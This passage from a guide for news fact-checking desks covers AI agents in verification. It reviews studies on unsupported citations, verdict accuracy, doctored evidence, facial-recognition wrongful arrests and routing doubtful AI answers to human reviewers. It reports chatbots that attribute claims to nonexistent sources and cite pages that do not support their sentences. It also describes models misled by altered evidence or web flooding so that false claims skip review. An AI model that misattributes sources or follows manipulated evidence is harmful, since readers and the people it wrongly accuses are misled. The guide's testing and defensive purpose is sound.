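| Weighing | It treats the air force's silence as confirmation | Ask what each source could have known |
| Writing the verdict | It links "14 people died in the strike" to a page that reports 14 wounded | Compare the sentence with the page |

Failing to check part of a claim is the easiest error to overlook, because every sentence the agent wrote may be correct. For example, an agent could give a well-sourced death toll for an explosion without finding out that a gas tank caused it.

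Repeated rumours can still mislead current chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked Meta AI about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The chatbot attributed the claim to a report in the magazine *Le Point*, but no such report existed. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation had turned up, and a hurried reader would probably have stopped before then.

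Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR. Questionable sources usually outnumber reliable ones an hour after an airstrike. A model may also find good evidence but not use it, a problem that *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) investigates.

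### Links that do not support the sentence

A link makes a sentence look as if someone has checked it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the links in AI research reports support the sentences that cite them. They gave 14 models 130 research questions, then had another LLM compare each cited sentence with the linked page.

For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of sentences that the linked page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked, and 94% led to a relevant page, yet the pages supported only 48% of the sentences. An editor who only checks that a few links open will learn almost nothing about whether the pages support the sentences.

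More searching made the citations worse. With at most two tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of the GPT-5.4 sentences that had citations. That share fell to 46% with ten calls and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell less, from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Investigators could therefore give an agent one part of a claim at a time, with a low limit on searches for each part.

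These figures probably overstate the problem. The software assigned each link to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that may have been the model's own comments. The judging model also counted uncertain cases as failures. A sentence can be true even if its link doesn't support it, although the investigator then has to find support elsewhere.

Other counts are lower. NPR cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, lacked support in the cited sources. Journalists at 22 organisations assessed answers from four AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that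 31% of the more than 3,000 answers had significant sourcing problems.

The one-in-nine figure is for single claims, while the broadcasters counted whole answers, which can each contain several claims. If one claim in nine lacks support and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 69% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

Giving a model the right document reduces unsupported claims but doesn't eliminate them. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a test by the company Vectara in which models summarise a supplied text. Gemini 4 Argon scored 12.1% for unsupported additions, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 7.0%.

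A missing citation needs different treatment from a wrong one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates sentences that the agent's material doesn't fully support, which may be false, from sentences that it does support but that lack a citation, which readers can't trace to a source.

The most useful instruction to give an AI agent is to quote the exact supporting passage beside every sentence it writes. Ordinary software can then confirm that the passage appears on the source page, and a person only has to judge whether it supports the sentence. Some tools already keep such a record; the system in *GauntletScore*, for example, stores the answers and source passages behind each verdict.

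### Eighty-two photographs overnight

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington Bothell, describes a fact-checking agent he built in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026). It took him about a month, drawing on eight years of experience with automated fact-checkers, and he tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. In November 2026 he gave it 82 new photographs from X, a mix of authentic and fake, old and recent, with accurate and misleading captions. The agent ran overnight without supervision and was finishing the next morning.

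One post claimed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. Caulfield's agent found a March 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also spotted green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy, but the publisher, Rockstar, had announced that the Xbox edition would reach North American stores on 7 June 2005. From this evidence, the agent concluded that the scene was fabricated. The picture also carried a SynthID watermark, which the agent couldn't read.

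Neither fact is enough alone. The Xbox copies show that the photograph can't be from 2004, but it could be a real photograph with the wrong date. The interview shows that the children can't be Bieber and Gomez, but the photograph could be a real one of two other children. The agent also cited distorted lettering on the game cases as a sign of AI generation.

Another post showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced the picture to a photograph from a film set in Melbourne, published in February 2023. In that photograph, he wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The paper in his hand, a truck's taillight, a white car and the pattern on a wall were the same in both pictures.

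A third post used an image of President Kennedy having a back brace fastened and claimed that the brace had caused his death. Caulfield added a watermark check by hand, which took about 30 seconds and showed that someone had used AI to make or edit the image. The finished check also included a real photograph of Kennedy wearing a brace and a medical review that describes the brace's role in his death as disputed. A cruder tool might have detected the fake image and labeled the whole story false.

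Caulfield writes that many of the 82 checks relied on older fact-checks, which he considers normal and valuable. He calls the results far beyond what one person in a thousand could do, but says the output "requires human validation". He predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely batched, AI-driven process, though he expects the profession to thrive.

The examples are impressive, and readers can follow the links to check them. But Caulfield built the agent and chose which results to show, and he doesn't report the number of errors in his post. To test his claim, fact-checkers who haven't seen the agent's answers would have to check the same 82 photographs. They could then count the agent's wrong verdicts, separately for authentic and fake photographs. They could also count the sentences its cited sources don't support and the important evidence it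 missed. They should count results separately for photographs that had already been fact-checked, because finding an existing answer is easier than working out a new one.

A second group should review the agent's output in the time a desk would normally allow, to measure how many of its errors reviewers catch. Even if none of the 82 verdicts were wrong, the true error rate could be nearly 4%.

His forecast may be right about the technology but too early for many organisations. Fengler reported that fact-checkers' guidelines often prohibit producing content automatically. Editors may take longer than seven months to rewrite those guidelines.

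### How often the verdicts are right

The largest older test is *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, from June 2025. Its five models had no web search and had to label each of 61,514 claims in 30 languages "true", "false" or "no verdict". The accuracy figures in the table cover only the claims each model answered.

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy | Correct, of all claims | Accuracy on claims stated as fact | Accuracy on claims worded as opinion |
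|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 42% | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17% | 69% | 58% | 58% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 64% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 41% | 45% | 57% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 34% | 43% | 61% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate when it answered, but the older GPT-3.5 gave more correct verdicts overall because it answered more often.

All five models did worse on claims stated as fact. The researchers suspect that the models judged claims by tone and plausibility, which helps with an outraged opinion but not with a plain figure. GPT-4o was right more often on claims made after its training data ended (80%) than on earlier ones (73%). That suggests it wasn't simply remembering answers, although the later claims may have been easier.

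Models that search the web do better. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with and without OpenAI's own search tool.

| Test set | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC: claims from 50 fact-checking organisations | 53.4% | 77.0% |
| QuanTemp++: claims about numbers and dates | 44.1% | 65.2% |
| ClaimPlus: recent claims on many subjects | 51.3% | 66.9% |
| SciFact: scientific claims | 79.3% | 79.3% |
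| HealthFC: health claims | 61.5% | 55.9% |
| Climate-FEVER: climate claims | 48.6% | 45.6% |

The 77.0% may be too high because GPT-5.4 may have found some published verdicts. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking websites for the agents that used their shared search tools, but apparently not for GPT-5.4. Their own small model, trained for the task, reached 75.4% on AVeriTeC with those sites blocked. However, GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model, so current agents probably score higher.

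Models have scored much higher, but on an easier task. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims, each with one of six ratings from the American fact-checker PolitiFact. Macro-F1 for the best setup rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. A model given such a summary has little left to judge, so the result supports searching published fact-checks first, but it doesn't show that a model can check a new claim. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) had found a similar pattern in smaller models, which judged claims well when given the fact-checking article but gained little from search results.

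Tests on false news stories give somewhat better results. In NPR's experiment, six chatbots with web access answered 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread, and debunked them about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than the first page of search results. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. Every story in both tests was false, so a chatbot that called everything false would have scored perfectly, and neither test measured how often chatbots reject true stories.

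AI models can give misinformation about a claim even after a fact-check of it has been published. Full Fact (2026) reports that several models gave it misinformation about circulating claims both before and after it had written about them.

A correct verdict is also of little use to a journalist if the evidence is wrong. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which a verdict on an image and its caption counted only if the evidence behind it was good enough. The winning system scored 54.6%.

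A model can also reach a correct verdict through different reasoning from a professional's. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), three models identified most of ten recent false scientific claims as incorrect. GPT-5's reasoning matched that of the human fact-checkers in 65% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7's in 28% and Qwen3-32B's in 12%. In its main test, the study accepted much of the differing reasoning as valid, but an editor can't assume that a correct verdict comes with a publishable argument.

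Asking a second model to check a verdict offers limited protection against error. *Fact-check?* (2026) compared verdicts by Grok, the chatbot on X, with Perplexity's. The two agreed more often than Grok and professional fact-checkers had in an earlier study, where agreement was 57.9% on 188 posts. The comparison is rough because the newer study left out mixed and unresolved cases. As with translations, agreement may only mean that both models relied on the same material.

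### When someone has altered the evidence

Most of these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the evidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested how two small models judged claims after the evidence had been deliberately tampered with. Shah took 190 claims in each of four languages, with the fact-checking article for each claim, and had an LLM remove any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah then deleted, replaced or altered some of the remaining sentences.

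Llama 3.1 8B was 80.0% accurate in English when the articles were intact. Misleading edits to the most relevant sentences reduced its accuracy to 22.1% at the milder of two settings and 16.8% at the stronger one. Deleting relevant sentences at the milder setting reduced it only to 55.8%. The model may detect that a fact is missing or supply it from what it has learned, whereas an altered fact supports the wrong verdict.

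Shah concludes that losses were larger in languages with less training text, but the accuracy figures don't clearly support this. At the stronger setting, accuracy fell by 63 percentage points in English and 46 in German. In Greek and Romanian, the model scored only 24.7% and 17.9% with intact articles, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Those low initial scores are the bigger problem for a desk working in those languages. Translating the claims into English raised them to 64.2% and 50.5%.

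Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and current ones should do better. The test was also harsh, because the model had to rely on a single doctored article. A person with nothing else to read would often be fooled too. An agent that searches can compare several sources, but this helps only if it does so and the sources are independent. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) examines the related risk that newer search agents will endorse manipulated web content. The fake *Le Point* report shows that at least one chatbot could still make this kind of error in July 2026.

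The desk can repeat Shah's test on the agent it plans to use by taking the saved evidence from 20 closed cases, changing one decisive fact in one document per case, and counting how often the agent points out the conflict with the other documents.

Having another AI grade the agent's reasoning isn't enough, because an explanation can follow altered evidence fairly closely and still support a false verdict. Shah's judging models scored how well each explanation used the evidence supplied, without checking the claim itself. In the English results, one judge's average score fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25, while accuracy fell by nearly four-fifths.

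### Claims that a record can settle

Some claims, such as those about a release date, a parliamentary vote or a published unemployment figure, can be checked against a record that everyone accepts. An agent is good at finding such records, including ones a person wouldn't think to look for. Its answer is also easy to check, because the reviewer only has to open the record and confirm that it covers the right place and period.

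GPT-5.4's results fit this explanation. Search made it much more accurate on claims about numbers and dates, but slightly less accurate on health and climate claims, where studies may disagree and the exact wording often matters. The explanation may also apply to older models, which did worse on facts than on opinions. They had no search tool and had to rely on what they had learned in training.

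The truth of other claims depends on context. "Crime has doubled under this government" may be true of the crimes police recorded but false according to a survey of victims. The answer also changes with the starting year, and somebody has to decide which comparison a listener would have taken the claim to mean. A model that stops after finding one correct figure may label a misleading claim "true". In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, GPT-3.5 was more likely to misjudge claims that fact-checkers had rated partly true or misleading than those they had rated false.

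Even a simple question can need a qualified answer. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on ten weeks of asking chatbots the same 22 questions. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But some presented old figures as current, and several models described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Claims with missing evidence are even harder for AI to judge. GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of 77.0% on AVeriTeC but a macro-F1 of 48.5 out of 100, which suggests that it did badly on the rarer verdicts, "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information". If it had an F1 of about 80 on both supported and refuted claims, it would have averaged about 17 on the other two verdicts. Investigators often need those two verdicts on the first day, when a confident "false" could discredit reports of a real attack.

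The Dorvana claim has all of these difficulties. A hospital register might settle the number of deaths. Whether the strike hit "the market" depends on whether readers would take that to include the block beside it. Determining whether it was an airstrike may require a metal fragment that nobody has photographed yet. The agent can search for a photograph of the fragment, but someone in Dorvana has to find the fragment first.

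### How far to delegate each step

Investigators can delegate evidence gathering at level 2. The agent searches and supplies the passages, and a person opens every source that the finding depends on. The person should also write the list of sub-claims first and spend a few minutes searching for evidence against the agent's conclusion. For background reading that no finding depends on, checking a sample is enough (level 3).

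A verdict that depends on context, wording or missing evidence belongs at level 1, where an investigator reads the evidence and writes down a verdict before looking at the agent's, then examines any difference between the two. If a single public record settles the claim, the agent can draft the verdict at level 2, and a person confirms it against the record. Verdicts checked only by sample (level 3) or not at all (level 4) are not safe to publish, because even the best accuracy measured on varied claims leaves too many errors.

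Running checks in batches doesn't change these levels, but it can leave reviewers with more work than they can finish in a day. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, an overnight run of 82 checks creates about 20 hours of work for the morning staff. A desk with two reviewers should probably run 40 or 50 checks and publish only the results the reviewers have finished checking.

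## Decisions to keep with people: naming, attributing and publishing

Suppose two more pieces of evidence arrive from Dorvana. A resident has photographed a metal fragment, and an AI agent identifies it as part of a bomb that the country's air force uses. A second clip shows a soldier directing trucks near the market, and a face search tool suggests his name. The desk has to decide whether to name the soldier, whether to blame the air force, and whether to call the attack deliberate. It also has to consider who might get hurt, ask the accused for a reply, and decide whether to publish.

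The fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed set clear limits on automation. Editors usually set such limits because AI makes more mistakes than people, because nobody can check its answer in time, or because someone has to be accountable for the decision.

### How long each reason lasts

Accuracy is the least durable reason, as the rapid progress in geolocation shows. A ban that rests on accuracy needs a date for retesting.

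The Associated Press (AP) has relaxed its rules on AI but still doesn't let it replace source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement. In August 2023, AP said its staff did not use ChatGPT to create publishable content, and told them to treat anything from a generative tool as unvetted source material. By July 2026, staff could use AI for translation, transcription, document summaries, headlines and early research, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). Better models probably explain part of the change.

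Whether anyone can check an answer in time depends largely on the evidence supplied with it. If the agent supplies a reference photograph of the bomb part it has identified, a weapons expert can compare the two images in minutes. If a face search tool supplies only a name, the desk has little to examine. Better tools and records can therefore remove the objection that nobody can check the answer in time, even if the model gets no more accurate.

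If the desk names the wrong soldier, it owes him an explanation and a correction, however rarely the tool errs. A model can't testify, pay damages or lose its job, so an editor could have good reason to refuse to delegate a decision even if delegating it could be safe by the expected-harm test.

An editor can take a model's answer seriously as evidence and still be the one who decides whether to accuse someone. If the model wrongly accused fewer people than editors do, ignoring its answers would harm innocent people.

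### Naming a person from an image

Police face recognition is the best-documented case of people being told to treat an AI suggestion only as a lead. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. It can return a close match even when the suspect isn't in the database.

Police rules have long treated a facial recognition match as an investigative lead, not an identification. The International Association of Chiefs of Police, quoted by the ACLU of Minnesota, calls a match "a strong clue, and nothing more". Detroit adopted such a policy in September 2019, but its officers wrongly arrested Robert Williams four months later and Porcha Woodruff in 2023.

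In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (April 2026), Yu and Wessler counted 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested because of false matches. They work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has brought lawsuits over some of these arrests. The table includes four people from their list and two others.

| Person and place | What police added to the match | Reason to doubt it |
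|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams, arrested in Oklahoma on Maryland warrants, 2021 | Detectives compared the photographs themselves | She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | A photo line-up | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect was not visibly so |
| Robert Dillon, arrested on a warrant from Jacksonville Beach, Florida, 2024 | A photo line-up | He lived more than 300 miles away, and number-plate scans showed no trace of his car near the scene |
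| Beau Burgess, Orlando, 2025 | A photo line-up | The police photograph of him was decades old |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | Nothing, according to his lawsuit | He was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque |
| Alvi Choudhury, England | Nothing that his lawyer mentions | He lived more than 100 miles away, and his photograph was over four years old |

The details of Dillon's case come from Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, and those of Burgess's case come from Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong*. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Choudhury's lawyer, Gould (2026), argues that police mistook an algorithm's best guess for the truth.

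These cases can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many false matches they discarded. They are better evidence of what goes wrong after a match. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law* summarises a *Washington Post* review of 23 police departments, which found that 15 had arrested suspects on matches without independent evidence. Most had policies against relying on a match alone. In eight cases that prosecutors or courts later dropped, police had skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi or using DNA and fingerprints they already held.

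### Why a line-up is not a second source

Some of the officers did look for confirmation. Police in Dillon's case pointed out that two witnesses had picked him from a group of similar photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups that followed a false match.

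The software and the witness both respond to the man's resemblance to the culprit, so the witness's choice may add little to the software's match. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is an even chance the matched man is guilty, and that witnesses pick a guilty man from six photographs 60% of the time. If an innocent man looks no more like the culprit than the other five do, a witness who picks someone will pick him about one time in six. Being picked then raises the probability that he is guilty from 50% to 78%. But if the software found him because he looks like the culprit, a witness might pick him half the time even though he is innocent, and being picked would raise the probability only to 55%.

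Evidence of where he was that day doesn't depend on his face, and it could clear him. As with geolocation, the best test of an AI's suggestion uses evidence other than the features that produced it.

Detroit's police chief blamed the line-up for Woodruff's arrest and said the software had worked as designed, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. He was partly right, but under the procedure his department had designed, a false match could lead to a line-up that appeared to confirm it.

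Kimberlee Williams's case shows how the source of a lead can also get lost as the lead is passed on. A bank's investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her and that she was a suspect in the first case. All three counties therefore suspected her because of one search by an unidentified person. The police didn't mention the software when they applied for a warrant, and Williams spent six months in jail.

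A newsroom can make the same mistake if "possible match, face search" in a reporter's notes becomes "identified as" in a draft. The "possible match" label should stay beside the name until the desk has independent evidence of the person's identity.

A rule that treats a facial recognition match as a "lead only" fails because it doesn't specify what further evidence is needed. Under a 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit officers can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar protection into law. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports, in an AI-generated summary, that Detroit's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. The drop doesn't show whether the remaining searches are more reliable.

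Courts have also started to insist on corroboration. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge saw good reason to believe a court would have refused the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the detective denies wrongdoing.

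For the soldier in Dorvana, independent evidence could be a unit roster, a dated post that places him in the town, or a colleague who names him without hearing the tool's suggestion. A match from a second face search tool wouldn't count as independent. Even with a roster, the desk may not need his name to report what happened.

### Attributing an act and inferring intent

To establish who was responsible, the desk needs to identify the bomb and then find out who had such bombs, who was flying that morning, and who gave the order. OHCHR tells investigators to learn the ways someone can be legally liable for a crime, which include committing it directly, aiding it and being responsible for it as a commander. Each requires different evidence. A radio recording of a pilot might help show who dropped the bomb, but not what the pilot's commander knew.

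The evidence for an attribution takes time to check, and somebody has to correct a false accusation. These are stronger reasons for keeping the decision with people than any claim that people are good at it. After the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in 2023, CNN, *The New York Times* and others at first relied on the health ministry in Gaza, which held Israel responsible. As Columbia Journalism Review recounts, some of the visual investigations that followed contained inaccurate information or reached no conclusion, and newsrooms published amendments and editors' notes. None of the benchmarks described so far tests whether AI would have done better.

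AI can still help people reach that decision. OHCHR advises investigators to develop several working hypotheses without favouring one. An agent can make the best case for each possible cause, such as an air force bomb, an opposing group's rocket or an exploding gas tank, then list the evidence that would distinguish them. This is useful when everyone on the team already suspects the air force.

Intent is even harder to establish, because footage doesn't show what a pilot or commander was thinking. Suppose two explosions hit the same block 20 minutes apart. The second may have been an attack on rescuers, or a late strike on the original target by a crew that couldn't see the rescuers. Orders, earlier warnings and the pattern of other strikes could help the desk decide between these explanations.

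A model summarising the evidence might still write that the air force "targeted" the market, because news reports often use that word. An editor should check every AI draft for words that imply intent, such as "targeted", "deliberate" and "indiscriminate". "Hit" is the accurate word until the desk has evidence of intent. OHCHR also asks for neutral language and a clear distinction between public information and the investigators' own judgement.

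### Weighing harm and asking for a reply

Accurate findings can endanger people. *Ethical considerations for open-source investigations into international crimes* proposes safety and dignity as values alongside accuracy, because investigations can harm survivors, investigators and the public. OHCHR extends the concern for safety to the accused.

Publishing the diagram that shows where the camera stood in Dorvana would let readers check the location, but it might lead the security services to the witness's window. The IFCN code requires that readers be able to repeat a fact-check, except where the detail would compromise a source's security. OHCHR also warns of a "mosaic effect", in which anonymous pieces of information identify someone when combined.

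A model may well be better than a tired editor at spotting a reflected face or a number plate, and the desk should use it for that. But it may have no information that a militia moved into the street last week, or that the witness agreed to share the video only if nobody showed the view from her balcony, so someone has to ask her. The desk may not discover a mistake until after it has harmed her, so a good record on earlier articles is little reassurance.

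Giving the accused a chance to reply can expose errors that internal review misses. In May 2026 *The New York Times* corrected an article weeks after publication because a remark it had attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI-generated summary. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* reports that the paper's Canada bureau chief wrote the article. Calling Poilievre's office to confirm the quotation would probably have caught the error.

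Under the IFCN code, fact-checkers contact whoever made a claim where possible, but they needn't wait indefinitely and may avoid contact for safety or other legitimate reasons. This protects the person who posted "Airstrike on the market", but the code has no equivalent rule for the air force or a soldier accused by the finding. OHCHR comes closer by requiring reports to include exculpatory information. A desk that accuses someone should therefore write its own rule for contacting them, with a reasonable deadline for a reply.

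AI can translate the questions and list the points a reply leaves unanswered, but a person has to read the reply while there is still time to change the finding. If Caulfield is right that fact-checkers will be supervising large AI-run batches by mid-2027, waiting for replies may become the slowest part of the job.

### Publishing, and what a signature is worth

Newsroom rules on AI mostly concern who approves the output. AP's 2026 rules require a journalist to review all AI output. The BBC's guidelines, updated by June 2025, require human oversight and editorial approval for anything that uses AI, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Independent producers must also make a senior editorial figure responsible for the use of AI. Writing for the British press regulator IPSO in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*,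 Steigenberger explains that the Editors' Code covers everything a member publishes, whatever tools produced it.

Other codes are starting to address AI. As of February 2026, the IFCN code had no clause on AI, though it required organisations to state who exercises editorial control. The US Society of Professional Journalists has drafted the first revision of its code in 12 years, mainly because of AI, according to Noveck (2026) in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*. The society can't enforce its code.

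A serious objection to requiring a signature is that a person who signs what they cannot assess is accountable in name only. An editor with an hour to approve 82 overnight checks can give each one 44 seconds. Readers will assume that someone examined the evidence, and if a check is wrong, the editor will take the blame for a decision that the model effectively made. The person harmed will get an apology but no explanation. The wrongful arrests support this objection, since detectives had signed the warrant applications and that didn't protect the people named in them. Reviewers also tend to over-rely on AI, so another signature may not help.

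A person should decide whether to name, attribute or publish, because nobody would be answerable if the model decided. Since a signature doesn't make a finding reliable, whoever signs must also be able to explain the finding. Accountability therefore depends on the desk having made its evidence checkable.

OHCHR sets the clearest standard for these decisions. The head of an investigation, who often has to testify in court, must know what the team did and be able to answer questions about its methods, tools and the reasoning behind its decisions. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* argues that the Berkeley Protocol is of little use to reporters because it was written for international investigations, and OHCHR accepts that its requirements may be stricter than journalism's. But this requirement is easy to apply in a newsroom. Before publication, the editor can try to explain to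 a colleague, without opening the AI tool, what supports the accusation, what would have disproved it and what the accused would say. If the editor can't, the desk should publish only what the editor can explain, perhaps that an explosion killed people near the market and that its cause is unknown.

This test will have a serious drawback if models start reaching correct conclusions that no editor can follow. Editors already rely on weapons experts whose work they can't fully assess, but an expert can answer questions and take responsibility for an opinion. A model with a long record of accurate results might eventually deserve similar trust as a source of evidence, but it still couldn't answer for an accusation. The desk would need to find a person who could, or leave the accusation out.

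### How far to delegate each decision

Decisions about naming, attribution, intent, harm, how to handle replies and publication belong at level 1. AI can suggest an answer, but a person weighs the evidence and decides. A face search result should stay out of the draft until a different kind of evidence supports the name.

A model can do much of the preparation at level 2, with a person checking each output. It can set out rival explanations, look for details that identify a witness and draft the questions for the accused. A person should send those questions, because a misaddressed email could reveal the investigation or a source before the desk has decided anything.

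## Routing work to people and choosing what reviewers see

When an editor has 82 overnight checks and a few hours to review them, it is better for reviewers to spend that time on the checks most likely to be wrong. If they give every check the same few minutes, they spend most of the day on sound ones and too little on the mistakes. The editor therefore needs a way to recognise likely mistakes in advance. The editor also has to choose what reviewers see, because a persuasive AI explanation can lead someone to approve a mistake they would have caught alone.

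Jain and colleagues studied both decisions in the Google DeepMind experiments that compared an AI rater with human raters on 1,918 AI-written sentences.

### Sending doubtful answers to people

In confidence-based routing, a desk accepts AI answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to people. This improves accuracy only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong and people do better than the AI on the low-confidence answers.

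The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a rating. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence and dropped the runs with formatting errors, which left an average of about 33 runs per sentence. The most common rating became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that gave that rating became its confidence. If 20 of 33 runs agreed, the confidence was 0.61.

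They sent the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less to people and accepted the AI's answer on the other 1,638. The error counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Errors on the 280 | Errors on the other 1,638 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% | 111 | 125 | 87.7% |
| People without help, by majority vote | 71.3% | 80 | 125 | 89.3% |
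| People shown search results and quotations, by majority vote | 84.5% | 43 | 125 | 91.3% |

Routing worked because the AI made nearly half of its errors on 15% of the sentences. Even the majority votes of people who judged all 1,918 sentences without help were less accurate than the AI, although an appendix to the study gives their accuracy as 84.7% rather than 80.6%.

A small desk should expect less improvement than the table shows, because the table's results relied on about five or six people voting on each doubtful sentence. In a related experiment, single reviewers were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences without help and 73.3% with search results and quotations. With one reviewer per sentence, overall accuracy would be about 88.7% without help and 89.6% with that evidence, so a single reviewer with evidence would provide roughly half the improvement in the table.

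Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) found a similar benefit from routing in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. About 1,500 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with GPT-4o's probability estimate for each. They were right 73.5% of the time, and following GPT-4o would have made them right 73.3% of the time. From this, the researchers calculated that the best policy was to accept the AI's answer when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and to send the other statements to people. They predicted that this would be 75.1% accurate if people saw the AI's estimate and 74.8% if they didn't. A second experiment tested five policies, and the results were all within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing which statements people judged, rather than from showing them the AI's estimate.

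### Choosing the threshold

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. A desk also has to consider reviewers' time and how much harm an error would do, and the decision rule for testing a tool can be adapted for this. Accepting an AI answer that has a probability c of being right carries an expected loss of (1 − c)L, while a person's answer costs h + qL. As before, h is the person's time, q the person's error rate and L the loss from one undetected error. The desk should accept the AI's answer when

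c > 1 − q − h/L.

Suppose a reviewer takes 15 minutes and is wrong 5% of the time. If an error is as bad as losing 300 minutes of work, the threshold is 90%. If it is as bad as losing 3,000 minutes, the threshold is 94.5%. As errors become more serious, the threshold approaches 95%, the reviewer's own accuracy. A desk that doesn't want to trade other people's safety for its own time should use 95%.

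The formula works only if the AI's confidence is well calibrated. The desk should choose the threshold on one set of closed cases and test it on another. Jain and colleagues chose and tested their threshold on the same sentences, which may have made routing look slightly better than it is.

### The errors that no reviewer saw

In the best arrangement, about 168 errors remained. Roughly 125 of them, or three in four, were among the 1,638 answers that no person had seen. Even perfect reviewers could have removed only the other 43. A desk that measures only what its reviewers miss would overlook most of its mistakes, so it also needs to audit a sample of the answers accepted without review.

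Reviewers with the same skills as these raters couldn't do that audit well. The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the accepted sentences, while majority votes of unaided raters would have been right on 82% to 87%. If the AI's errors and the raters' errors were independent, the AI would have been right in about two of every three disagreements, so most of the errors the raters reported in an audit wouldn't be real.

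The auditors therefore have to be more reliable than the ordinary reviewers. Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three people specially trained in fact-checking as the study's reference answers. A news desk could use its most experienced checkers as auditors, give them more time and have them work from primary sources without seeing the AI's answer.

High confidence can also mislead, because agreement among repeated runs measures consistency rather than accuracy. If a false story dominates the search results, all 50 runs may find it and agree. Nobody tried to deceive the rater in this study, but a propagandist who floods the web with copies of one claim could both mislead an AI and raise its confidence enough that the claim skips human review. A person should therefore check any claim that someone has a motive to fake, however confident the AI is.

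### Evidence helps more than a verdict

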